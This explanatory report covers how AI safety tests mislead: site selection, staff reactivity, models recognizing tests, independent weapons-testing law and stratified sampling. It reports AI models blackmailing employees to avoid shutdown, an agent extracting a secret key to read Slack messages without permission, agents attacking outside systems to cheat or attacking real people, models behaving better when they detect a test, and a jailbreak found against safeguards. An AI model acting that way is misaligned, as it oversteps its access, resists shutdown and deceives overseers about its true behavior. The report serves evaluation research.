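- A questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers. An agent can combine many small actions, each of which looks harmless.
- A questionnaire usually ends after one answer. An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- The software around an agent gives it memory and prompts it to plan, which can change how the model reasons.

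The strongest evidence they cite comes from studies that tested the same model in chat and as an agent. Models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. A questionnaire can therefore be an easy test for agents, even when its questions are about murder or theft.

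Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and the question open. Much of the evidence also comes from scenarios that researchers designed to bring out bad behavior. In one scenario, agents blackmailed employees in up to 96 percent of cases to avoid a shutdown. Such results show that an agent can behave much worse than its chat answers suggest, but they do not show how often it will in real use.

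Replaying agents' real work would help to answer that, but it is harder than replaying a chat because the agent may delete files or send messages. OpenAI's researchers therefore had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. An AI judge was then shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated record only 11.6 percent of the time.

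Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used this method to replay 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra in 34 tasks (0.063 percent) and by GPT-5.6 Sol in 73 (0.135 percent). OpenAI also ran a deliberately harsh test that gave agents extremely difficult hacking problems and a chance to cheat by attacking a system outside the assignment. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of attempts, while Astra never did.

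The harsh test gave a far higher failure rate than the replay of ordinary work for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a lower one for Astra. In one replayed task, an employee asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. A reader who saw only the harsh test might have concluded that Astra respects the limits of its assignments.

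OpenAI treats the replay mainly as evidence about its own internal use. The replay included only tasks that used at least one tool and whose files and conversation OpenAI could reconstruct. Customers may give agents very different work, such as paying invoices or answering complaints, and their staff may be slower than OpenAI's engineers to notice when an agent has done more than it should.

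## Systems and staff that behave differently under test

A test can mislead even when its sites are chosen at random, because staff at those sites still notice that they are being tested. If nurses take more care during a pilot, or a chatbot responds differently to prompts that look like an exam, the failure rate under test will differ from the rate in ordinary use at the same sites. This is called *reactivity*, and the extra spending by Chinese officials during policy trials is another example.

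Reactivity can combine with site selection bias, as in the invented population of 1,000 clinics. The true failure rate there was 1.35 percent, but the developer's usual choice of clinics gave 0.74 percent. Suppose that staff who notice a test double-check more of the assistant's advice, and that this cuts failures by 40 percent at every clinic.

| Measured failure rate | Staff don't notice the test | Staff notice the test |
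|---|---|---|
| Representative clinics | 1.35% | 0.81% |
| Developer's usual choice of clinics | 0.74% | 0.44% |

With both errors, the developer measures about a third of the true rate. A developer who measured about 0.8 percent couldn't tell from that number whether the choice of clinics or the extra care had lowered it. Even a test at all 1,000 clinics would give 0.81 percent if the staff noticed the test.

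Reactivity can also raise the measured rate. If an engineer asks the nurses every afternoon what went wrong, the pilot will record mistakes that nobody would otherwise have written down.

### Help that ends with the pilot

A developer that needs a pilot to succeed may train the staff in person, send engineers when something breaks and phone the clinic every week. Later customers are unlikely to get the same attention. In the Nairobi study of AI Consult, Penda Health coached its clinicians, which may have accounted for part of the improvement.

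Coaching makes a result misleading if only the pilot clinics receive it, because the developer has then measured a product that nobody else can buy. Coaching that every buyer receives is part of the system as installed. Buyers could judge whether a result is misleading if developers reported how many hours of support each pilot clinic received and how many a paying customer can expect.

A randomized comparison removes some of this error. Suppose unaided staff miss a serious condition in 3 percent of visits and staff with the assistant miss one in 1.5 percent, and that knowing about the study cuts misses by a third in both groups. The measured rates will be 2 percent and 1 percent. Both are too low, but the assistant still halves the misses. Randomization doesn't remove the effect of coaching staff to use the assistant, because only the group with the assistant receives it. To measure that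 effect, a developer could stop the coaching at a random half of the pilot clinics and keep counting misses at all of them.

### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is probably testing it. Williams and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's deployment simulation, measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

- They gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 the whole conversation and asked whether it was a test or real use.
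- They had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.
- They had another monitor look for reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model, which they call metagaming.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
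|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of software repair | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

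The three measures give very different results for the same tests. Asking GPT-5.2 directly shows what it *can* recognize when prompted, which may be more than it notices while working. It seemed to classify conversations mostly by format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The monitor checked only for statements about alignment tests, so the zeros for SWE-Bench and AIME don't mean that the model took these for ordinary requests.

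If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, these percentages matter a great deal. Suppose it fails once per 1,000 conversations it thinks are tests and four times per 1,000 it thinks are real use. A traditional test, which the model nearly always recognizes, would find a rate of about 1 per 1,000. In real use, where it suspects a test about 5 percent of the time, the rate would be about 3.8 per 1,000, and a simulated deployment would find almost the same rate. The weakest step in this calculation is the assumption that GPT-5.2's answers when asked whether a conversation is a test are a guide to what it notices when nobody asks.

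Researchers who count only the times a model says it is being tested miss a good deal of test recognition, but they can also look for signs of it in the model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic found such signs in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a related software test, and in 16 percent of a test for destructive actions while coding. The figure was under 1 percent in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

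### What Anthropic and AISI reported for Mythos 5.2

Two organizations measured evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before or around its release in November 2026 and got widely different figures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version. In 96 percent of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

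*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure of 43 percent from Anthropic's own safety document. Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. By the same measure, the figures were 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

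The two figures don't conflict. AISI counted every run in which the possibility of a test came up, while Anthropic counted only those in which awareness of being tested seemed to affect a choice. The tests also differed.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior. The affected choice could be a safer action or a more reckless one, so the 43 percent doesn't tell a reader whether the failure rate in Anthropic's tests is too low or too high. Comparing failures in the 43 percent of transcripts with failures in the rest wouldn't settle the matter either, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most provocative.

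Anthropic has acknowledged the problem with earlier models. It described evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a group of tests that placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations where it had a chance to commit blackmail or attempt murder. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was in a test, so the company didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind.

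### Changing the label and keeping the task

The most direct way to check whether awareness matters is to change what a model is told about the test and keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in an environment built to elicit improper shortcuts from models. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

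| Model | Took a shortcut, no label | Took a shortcut, with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The label had little effect on Fable 5.1 and a large effect on Fable 5.2. A developer who used the labeled version would report that Fable 5.2 took 87 percent fewer shortcuts than Fable 5.1, but without the label the reduction is 40 percent. Reactivity can therefore exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next when the two models react by different amounts.

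peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and few real users would open a request with such a sentence. The unlabeled version was also still a test, so 34 percent isn't an estimate for real use.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had earlier found an effect in the same direction when they trained models to scheme less. The training worked in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behavior rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fell when they added it. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models' awareness that they were being tested.

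Awareness of being tested may also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in simulations as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Discarding such failures could make the measured failure rate too low, although counting all of them could make it too high, since a model that believes nobody is real may behave better when it knows that somebody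 is.

### One score and two unknown rates

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that an ordinary test score can't show how much a model's behavior differs between testing and use. They define the *evaluation differential* as T − D, where T is the failure rate in test-like conditions and D is the failure rate on the same tasks in conditions like those of real use. The differential is negative if the test makes the model look safer than it is.

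The proof concerns a score that gives equal weight to test-like and realistic conditions. Suppose one model always fails in test-like conditions and never in realistic ones, while another fails half the time in both. Each scores 50 percent, but the differential is 100 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. Repeating the test would only give a more precise estimate of the 50 percent average.

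The conclusion depends on the evaluator having only the average. If the evaluator reports the two conditions separately, anyone can find the gap by subtracting one rate from the other. The proof also shows only that a gap *could* exist behind a given score, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has one.

Vishwarupe and colleagues overstate their result slightly when they write that no such score can rule out quite different behavior in the two conditions. If a share w of the test is test-like, the score is

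S = wT + (1 − w)D

Since T can't be less than zero, D can't be more than S/(1 − w). Ignoring chance variation, a model that fails 1 percent of the time on an evenly mixed test therefore fails at most 2 percent of the time in the realistic half. But the limit weakens as the realistic share shrinks, and it disappears when w is 1. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every traditional test as a test, so w is probably close to 1 for most published safety scores.

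A safety claim can be false even when the test result seems to support it. In an example from the paper, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in use is below 10 percent. If other evidence indicates that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 percent. The 20-point figure is an assumption and could not have been derived from the test score.

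AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or greater awareness of the test would lower the newer models' scores.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose estimating the differential by running the same tasks on the same version of a model in both kinds of condition. The scoring rule must also give identical answers the same score. If an AI grader is stricter with answers that look like exam papers, the evaluator will attribute the grader's inconsistency to the model.

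### When awareness doesn't matter

High rates of awareness don't by themselves show that a test is misleading. A model may recognize a math contest problem and solve it just as it would for a student. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and classify the effect of Anthropic's SWE-bench finding as undetermined, because nobody had measured the same behavior in matching realistic conditions. Behavior can also change without the model recognizing a test. They cite an AISI study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their prompts as questions. NIST takes a similar view of models that solve test tasks in unintended ways. If a solution defeats the evaluator's purpose, that affects the validity of the measurement whether or not the model understood the purpose.

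Developers can also make tests that models seldom recognize. The simulated deployment of GPT-5.2 came within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures of awareness, while the scheming tests differed from real use by a factor of more than 1,400 on stated awareness. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists realistic tests among the main remedies, along with limiting what models learn about evaluations in training and suppressing awareness during the test. But realism doesn't guarantee accuracy, as OpenAI's poor forecast of calculator hacking showed.

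The remedy is also hardest to apply to the most serious risks. OpenAI could replay ordinary conversations because it had more than a million of them. No developer has a comparable record of real situations in which a model could have blackmailed someone, so evaluators have to invent them, and the model may recognize that they are invented. When nobody can construct a defensible realistic version of a task, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend reporting the differential as undetermined and limiting the safety claim to the test conditions.

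## Tests set by someone other than the developer

If a developer's choice of setting can bias a test, one remedy is to have someone else choose the setting. The United States has tried this with weapons testing since 1983.

### How the law sets up a weapons test

The American military services once tested their own weapons with little outside supervision. In 1983, Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Senator Warren's office (2026) traces this decision to scandals such as the malfunctioning of M16 rifles in Vietnam. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (National Research Council, 1998) adds that program staff had a reason to hide results that might delay or end their programs.

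The U.S. Code's *Title 10* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The services still run these tests, but for major programs the law limits their control and the manufacturer's:

- The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can go straight to the Secretary of Defense.
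- The director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing, and decides how many weapons the test needs.
- Computer modeling or simulation alone doesn't count as a test.
- The manufacturer's employees can't help run the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
- Full production can't begin until the director has reported to the Secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and the weapon suitable for combat.

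The manufacturer's employees may take part in the weapon's test only if they will also maintain it in combat, because their work is then part of the system. A pilot of an AI system could easily adopt the same rule to address the problem of help that ends when the pilot does.

The law leaves some gaps. If the department puts a weapon into use before the decision on full production, the U.S. Code requires the director to report only as soon as practicable afterward. The program under test also pays for the test.

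### Faults that remained in 1998

Fifteen years after the law passed, the National Research Council panel still found ways for a program's staff to influence its test. Program managers won promotion by getting their weapons to the next stage, and a tester under their influence might design a test that partly reflected their views. After the test, a "scoring conference" of six to eight people, including the program manager's representatives, decided which apparent failures to count. If a weapon failed in 10 of 100 trials and the group excluded four of the failures, the official failure rate would drop from 10 percent to about 6 percent (6 in 96). The panel called its account of these incentives stylized and somewhat oversimplified, so it shows how the pressure can work but not how often it changes a result.

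The panel also thought the most troubled programs might have the smallest testing budgets, because fixing the weapon used up the money. It recommended giving the director access to a reserve fund for extra tests.

An independent office also needs enough people. In 1987, government auditors found that the director's staff observed too few tests in person and that many of their reports copied the services' documents word for word. Officials blamed understaffing. By 1998 the office had corrected many of these faults, and its reviews had improved the services' test plans.

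A small test gives an imprecise estimate, even when a well-staffed office runs it. The panel's example is an order for 1,000 missiles that should come within lethal range of their targets at least 80 percent of the time. To estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 90 percent confidence, testers would have to fire about 148 missiles. If they fired 20, the margin would be about 15 points. Testers also want results by day and by night and against different kinds of attack, which leaves fewer firings for each condition.

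No one can draw a random sample of future battles, so the director has to judge what counts as realistic. Weapons tests therefore use purposive selection, even though the manufacturer doesn't do the selecting. After reviewing parts of the planned tests of the Longbow Apache helicopter, the panel still considered them extremely useful for understanding how the helicopter would perform with typical users, by day and night, and under different attack scenarios.

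The best evidence that independent testing reduces bias would come from comparing test results with later performance in the field. The panel found no well-maintained collection of such data. Four decades of weapons testing therefore show how to take the choice of test environment away from a developer, but not how much more accurate the results become.

### Fewer testers since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argues that redundant functions there were slowing the delivery of weapons. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, although Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) puts its actual workforce at 94. By January 2026 the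 office had grown back to 45 civilian posts.

That figure comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff cuts were one reason, and another was that some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But the remaining staff told GAO they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reports that the office also stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new rifle, the XM7.

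GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

Another way to avoid independent testing is to choose a different route to approval. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast track for new weapons, and its staff worried that the services could use that track to avoid testing requirements. If the services sent their weakest weapons through it, the independently tested weapons would look better than new weapons in general, even with honest testing. GAO reports the staff's concern but gives no evidence that this has happened.

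In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon also made the office's annual reports harder for the public to read. It removed them from its public web pages and began requiring a military access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Officials said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. POGO, a watchdog group, found that direct links to the reports still worked on August 17 and posted those links.

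The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed after Hegseth's 2025 memo, requires the department to request enough money for the director's duties, according to Senator Warren's office. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that the administration has still proposed cutting the budget of the director's office by two thirds for 2027.

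### Who sets outside tests of AI

No comparable office exists for AI. The main outside evaluators of leading models are government bodies, such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, and private organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms on which such evaluators worked as of December 2025. Several of its co-authors work for evaluators, so they know those terms well but would also gain from the wider auditing they recommend.

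| Decision | Major American weapons, by law | Leading AI models, in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an outsider takes part | Congress requires it | The developer decides |
| The test plan | The director must approve it | The parties agree on it in a confidential contract, and the developer can influence its scope and timing |
| Access | The services must give the director all their operational test results | Most evaluators get only what ordinary customers get |
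| Publication | Congress gets the director's report unaltered | The developer can influence what comes out, and some developers don't name their evaluators |

Outside evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Brundage and colleagues compare this dependence to financial auditing, where firms that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients missed disasters such as Enron. Even so, government testers have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

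Government testing can be opaque too. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before release. The department later removed the details from its website, according to the ARY News article *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

Developers and outside testers often each choose part of a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, while AISI's experts devised the attack and built the software to carry it out. They found a single method that got forbidden answers across the requests. OpenAI's choice of requests didn't produce a flattering result here, but the test doesn't show how the safeguards would handle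 other requests.

METR uses its own tasks and software to estimate the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting loopholes, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An outside evaluator's decision about which successes to count therefore changed the result by about a factor of two.

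OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. It asks those who measure abilities to run at least one baseline test in Codex, its coding agent. When the ability tested is dangerous, this advice makes the model look riskier, not safer.

### Legal duties to match the setting of use

Unlike American weapons law, European law leaves the choice of test data to the developer but requires the data to be representative. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, says that the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. A developer that tested a hiring tool only on applicants in Paris would have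 trouble justifying its use across rural Poland.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). It isn't yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret "sufficiently representative". Article 10 concerns data sets, so a developer could satisfy it with well-chosen records and still pilot the system only at hospitals it prefers.

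### Independent tests at unrepresentative sites

Independence and representativeness are separate properties, and earlier examples cover all four combinations.

| Who chose | Chosen by judgment or convenience | Drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI's challenging prompts | OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations |
| An outsider | The later randomized trial in Nairobi | Two of the 129 publicly funded British medical trials |

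The later Nairobi trial was independent of OpenAI but used nearly the same clinics as the earlier study. Its independence protected the analysis from OpenAI's interests but did not make the clinics more typical of Kenya. OpenAI's replay was not independent, but it used a random sample of conversations, limited to the kinds the company had decided to include.

The formula for site selection bias, Cov(p, r)/E(p), doesn't depend on who set the chances of selection. An outside evaluator who picks the same clinics as the developer, perhaps because they keep good records and answer email, will get the same biased result.

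An evaluator with no preference among clinics can still end up with an unrepresentative sample. In the invented population of 1,000 clinics, the true failure rate was 1.35 percent and the developer expected to measure 0.74 percent. If an independent evaluator invites every clinic, and 50 percent of the easiest, 40 percent of the middle group and 10 percent of the hardest agree, the measured rate will be about 0.91 percent. Replacing the developer closes only about a quarter of the gap between the developer's figure and the true rate. The rest remains because harder clinics agree to take part less often.

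Outsiders can also be biased. An evaluator who wants to be invited back may avoid embarrassing the developer, while one who wants attention may look for the most alarming failure. Drawing sites at random guards against both biases in the selection, but it doesn't stop anyone from reclassifying failures afterward or withholding a bad result. Independence helps most with those two problems.

### What developers can do better

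Developers have logs of user conversations. Only OpenAI, for example, can replay private ChatGPT conversations. An outside tester who has to invent prompts may be completely independent but still know much less than the developer about what users ask.

Developers also know how to run their systems. In one AISI test of hacking ability, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved its performance by up to 59 percent. An outsider with a small budget or unsuitable software could conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. This objection to poorly equipped outside testing is sound, even though OpenAI has a commercial interest in evaluators using its tools.

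Developers change their products often, and Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They also say that most outside assessments are done only once. A developer, by contrast, can rerun its tests on every new version.

These advantages don't require the developer to control the whole test. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to confidential information and letting them define their own measures. They set out four levels of assurance but consider the two highest not yet feasible. In a simpler arrangement, the developer would replay its own logs, while an outsider would sample the conversations, set the scoring rules in advance and publish the result.

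Even a thorough audit of a developer wouldn't show how often the rural clinic's diagnostic assistant will fail. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing companies that build leading models, not organizations that only install them, and they call for separate assessments in high-risk settings. Someone would still have to test the assistant with the clinic's nurses, patients and unreliable connection.

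## How to draw a representative set of sites

Survey statisticians have a standard procedure for estimating the failure rate across all 1,000 clinics. They define the target population, list its sites, sort the list into groups, draw sites at random from each group, replace refusals by a fixed rule, and weight the results. If no site refuses, this gives them a *probability sample*, in which every site in the target population had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A developer or an outsider can follow the same steps.

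### Lists of clinics, roads and conversations

The safety claim determines the target population. If a developer claims that its diagnostic assistant is safe in a country's public clinics, the target population is all of those clinics, including those that have never heard of the developer. The developer must also decide whether to average over clinics or over visits. An average over clinics counts a village clinic with ten visits a day as much as a city clinic with 300, but the risk to a typical patient depends on the average over visits.

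The evaluator then needs a sampling frame. For a clinic tool, a health ministry's register of licensed clinics would be better than the developer's customer list, because it includes clinics that haven't bought the tool. It would still miss clinics that opened recently. Where no good register exists, the evaluator can draw a sample of districts and send someone to list every clinic in each.

For a driverless car, a site is a stretch of road at a particular time. The sampling frame could pair each road segment in a road agency's inventory with each hour of the week, and busier segments could have a higher chance of selection. A list of trips from a travel survey may be more practical, since a car has to drive a whole route. Either frame could easily yield a sample with very few overnight lane closures, the hazard that Waymo's cars had trouble with on freeways. Roadwork permits could serve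 as a separate frame for these closures, although they would leave out emergency ones.

For a chatbot, the sampling frame could be a log of recent conversations from every product that uses the model. OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations used a narrower frame. A new product has no log, and last month's log can't contain uses people think of after the next release.

### Strata that predict failure

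Next, the evaluator sorts the frame into *strata*, groups of similar sites to sample separately. This is better than drawing from the whole frame only if the system fails more often in some strata than in others.

In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) studied what kind of information best predicts how an effect varies from place to place. They used census data to repeat one natural experiment more than 100 times in different countries and years, measuring whether parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, and how this affects the mother's work. Facts about the country and year reduced prediction errors more than facts about individual women did, though the researchers had few facts about individuals. For the diagnostic assistant, this is a reason to sort clinics by staffing and equipment as well as by patients' ages.

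Registers often lack the most useful facts. In *Using Auxiliary Data to Guide the Recruitment of Sites*, Olsen and Vasquez-Rossi (2023) describe this problem for American schools and warn that balancing a sample on weak predictors may make the estimate less precise without removing much bias. An evaluator could look for better predictors by running the assistant in shadow mode at a few dozen varied clinics and checking which clinic features correlate with unsafe advice.

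### Sixty clinics out of a thousand

In the invented population of 1,000 clinics, the true failure rate is 1.35 percent, and the three groups average 0.5, 1.5 and 6 percent. Suppose failure rates also vary within each group, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 3.0 percentage points, and the evaluator can test 60 clinics.

For a simple random sample, the error depends on the variance among all 1,000 clinics. Part of that variance comes from differences between the groups:

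0.6 × 0.85² + 0.3 × 0.15² + 0.1 × 4.65² = 2.60

The rest comes from differences within them:

0.6 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.6² + 0.1 × 3.0² = 1.03

The standard error is √((2.60 + 1.03)/60), or about 0.25 points.

If the evaluator uses the three groups as strata, the first part disappears, because the evaluator sets how many clinics come from each group instead of leaving it to chance. The squared standard error is then the sum of (W × S)²/n over the groups, where W is a group's share of all clinics, S is its standard deviation, and n is the number of its clinics in the test.

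| Clinics | W × S | Proportional: number tested, contribution | Best allocation: number tested, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 600 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 36, 0.0004 | 12, 0.0012 |
| Middle 300 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 18, 0.0018 | 18, 0.0018 |
| Hardest 100 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30 | 6, 0.0150 | 30, 0.0030 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 60, 0.0172 | 60, 0.0060 |
| Standard error | | 0.13 points | 0.08 points |

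(These figures ignore the finite-population correction, which would make the errors slightly smaller because the test covers a noticeable share of the clinics.)

The best allocation divides the 60 tests in proportion to W × S, so half of them go to the hardest tenth of the clinics. The easiest clinics are so alike that testing 12 of them is nearly as good as testing 36. The hardest clinics differ so much that the average of six could be far from the average for the whole group. Starting from the proportional design, moving one test from the easiest group to the hardest would raise the easiest group's contribution by about 0.00001 and lower the hardest group's by about 0.002.

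To use this allocation, the evaluator has to guess the standard deviations in advance. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If the standard deviation were really 0.6 points in every group, the 12, 18 and 30 split would have a standard error of 0.11 points, compared with 0.08 for the proportional design.

The example is also optimistic in two ways. It sorts clinics by their actual failure rates, but an evaluator would have to sort them by something like staffing, which predicts failure less well. It assumes the evaluator measures each clinic's rate exactly, but with only 500 visits per clinic, chance would raise the smallest standard error from 0.08 to about 0.10 points.

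### Replacing the clinics that refuse

Many sites will refuse, as most of the job training sites did. Olsen and Vasquez-Rossi cite one school trial in which 44 of the 50 districts approached declined or never replied, and another in which only 28 of 345 expressed interest. If the evaluator replaces the sites that refuse with friendly clinics, the selection is purposive again.

To prevent this, the evaluator puts the clinics in each stratum in random order and invites them in that order until enough have agreed. Another clinic from the same stratum replaces each one that refuses, which Olsen says can reduce the bias from refusals. *sitePickR* (Badillo-Goicoechea, Olsen and Stuart, 2022) describes free software for planning for refusals from the start.

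In the earlier example, where only 10 percent of the hardest clinics agreed to a test, averaging the volunteers' results gave about 0.91 percent. Weighting each group correctly would bring the expected result back to 1.35 percent, as long as the willing clinics in each group are typical of that group.

Only about ten of the hardest clinics would agree to take part, so the evaluator couldn't test 30. A split of 20, 30 and 10 would still have a standard error of only 0.10 points. The bigger worry is that the ten volunteers may be the best-run clinics in their group. If they averaged 4.5 percent instead of 6, the estimate would fall to 1.20 percent, and the evaluator couldn't detect the error from the data.

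Olsen and Vasquez-Rossi propose quotas to reduce this kind of bias. In their example, a survey shows that 66 percent of schools have a technology specialist, but the list of schools doesn't say which ones. Researchers who need 100 schools ask each willing school whether it has a specialist, and once they have 66 that do, they accept only schools without one. Olsen and Vasquez-Rossi tested the idea on simulated samples drawn from data on 42,752 American elementary schools, with schools that scored high on a hidden characteristic half as likely to take part. Quotas based on that characteristic reduced the bias, but researchers who use quotas have to turn away willing schools and recruit more. An evaluator of the diagnostic assistant could set similar quotas for clinics with unreliable internet.

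Random selection seems to be worth the effort even when many sites refuse. *Selecting Districts and Schools for Impact Studies in Education* (Litwok, Nichols and colleagues, 2023) simulated a school program and compared three ways of recruiting: starting with the largest districts and schools, choosing at random, and choosing the most typical. Choosing districts at random, and then choosing either random or typical schools, gave the most consistently representative samples. *Site Selection When Participation is Voluntary*, the Institute of Education Sciences' summary of the same project, reports that both random and balanced selection had less bias and smaller errors than purposive selection, even when a large share of sites declined.

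Choosing typical sites is riskier when the aim is to measure failures, because many failures may occur at the least typical clinics. An evaluator who prefers typical sites should choose them within each stratum.

### Weighting the results

With 12, 18 and 30 clinics in the test, each of the easiest clinics had a 2 percent chance of selection, each middle one 6 percent, and each of the hardest 30 percent. A plain average of the 60 results would come to about 3.55 percent, more than twice the true rate. To correct this, the evaluator counts each tested clinic as one divided by its chance of selection. Each of the 12 then represents 50 clinics, each of the 18 about 17, and each of the 30 about three. The weighted average is

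0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.35 percent

A developer that tests mostly at hard sites can therefore still publish a fair overall rate if it knows each site's chance of selection. It should also publish the rate for each stratum, because a buyer at one of the hardest clinics needs the 6 percent rate for those clinics more than the overall rate of 1.35 percent.

### Six health departments out of thirty

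With only a handful of sites, an ordinary random draw can easily miss the hardest ones altogether.

Samuel-Hodge, Kraschnewski and colleagues (2009), in *Optimized Probability Sampling of Study Sites to Improve Generalizability*, dealt with this by ruling out unbalanced combinations before drawing. They needed six county health departments in North Carolina for a trial of a weight-loss program. Of the 81 departments they invited, 43 were eligible and 30 of those were willing. There are 593,775 ways to choose six from 30. The researchers had a computer list them all and keep only the combinations with:

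- two small, two medium and two large counties;
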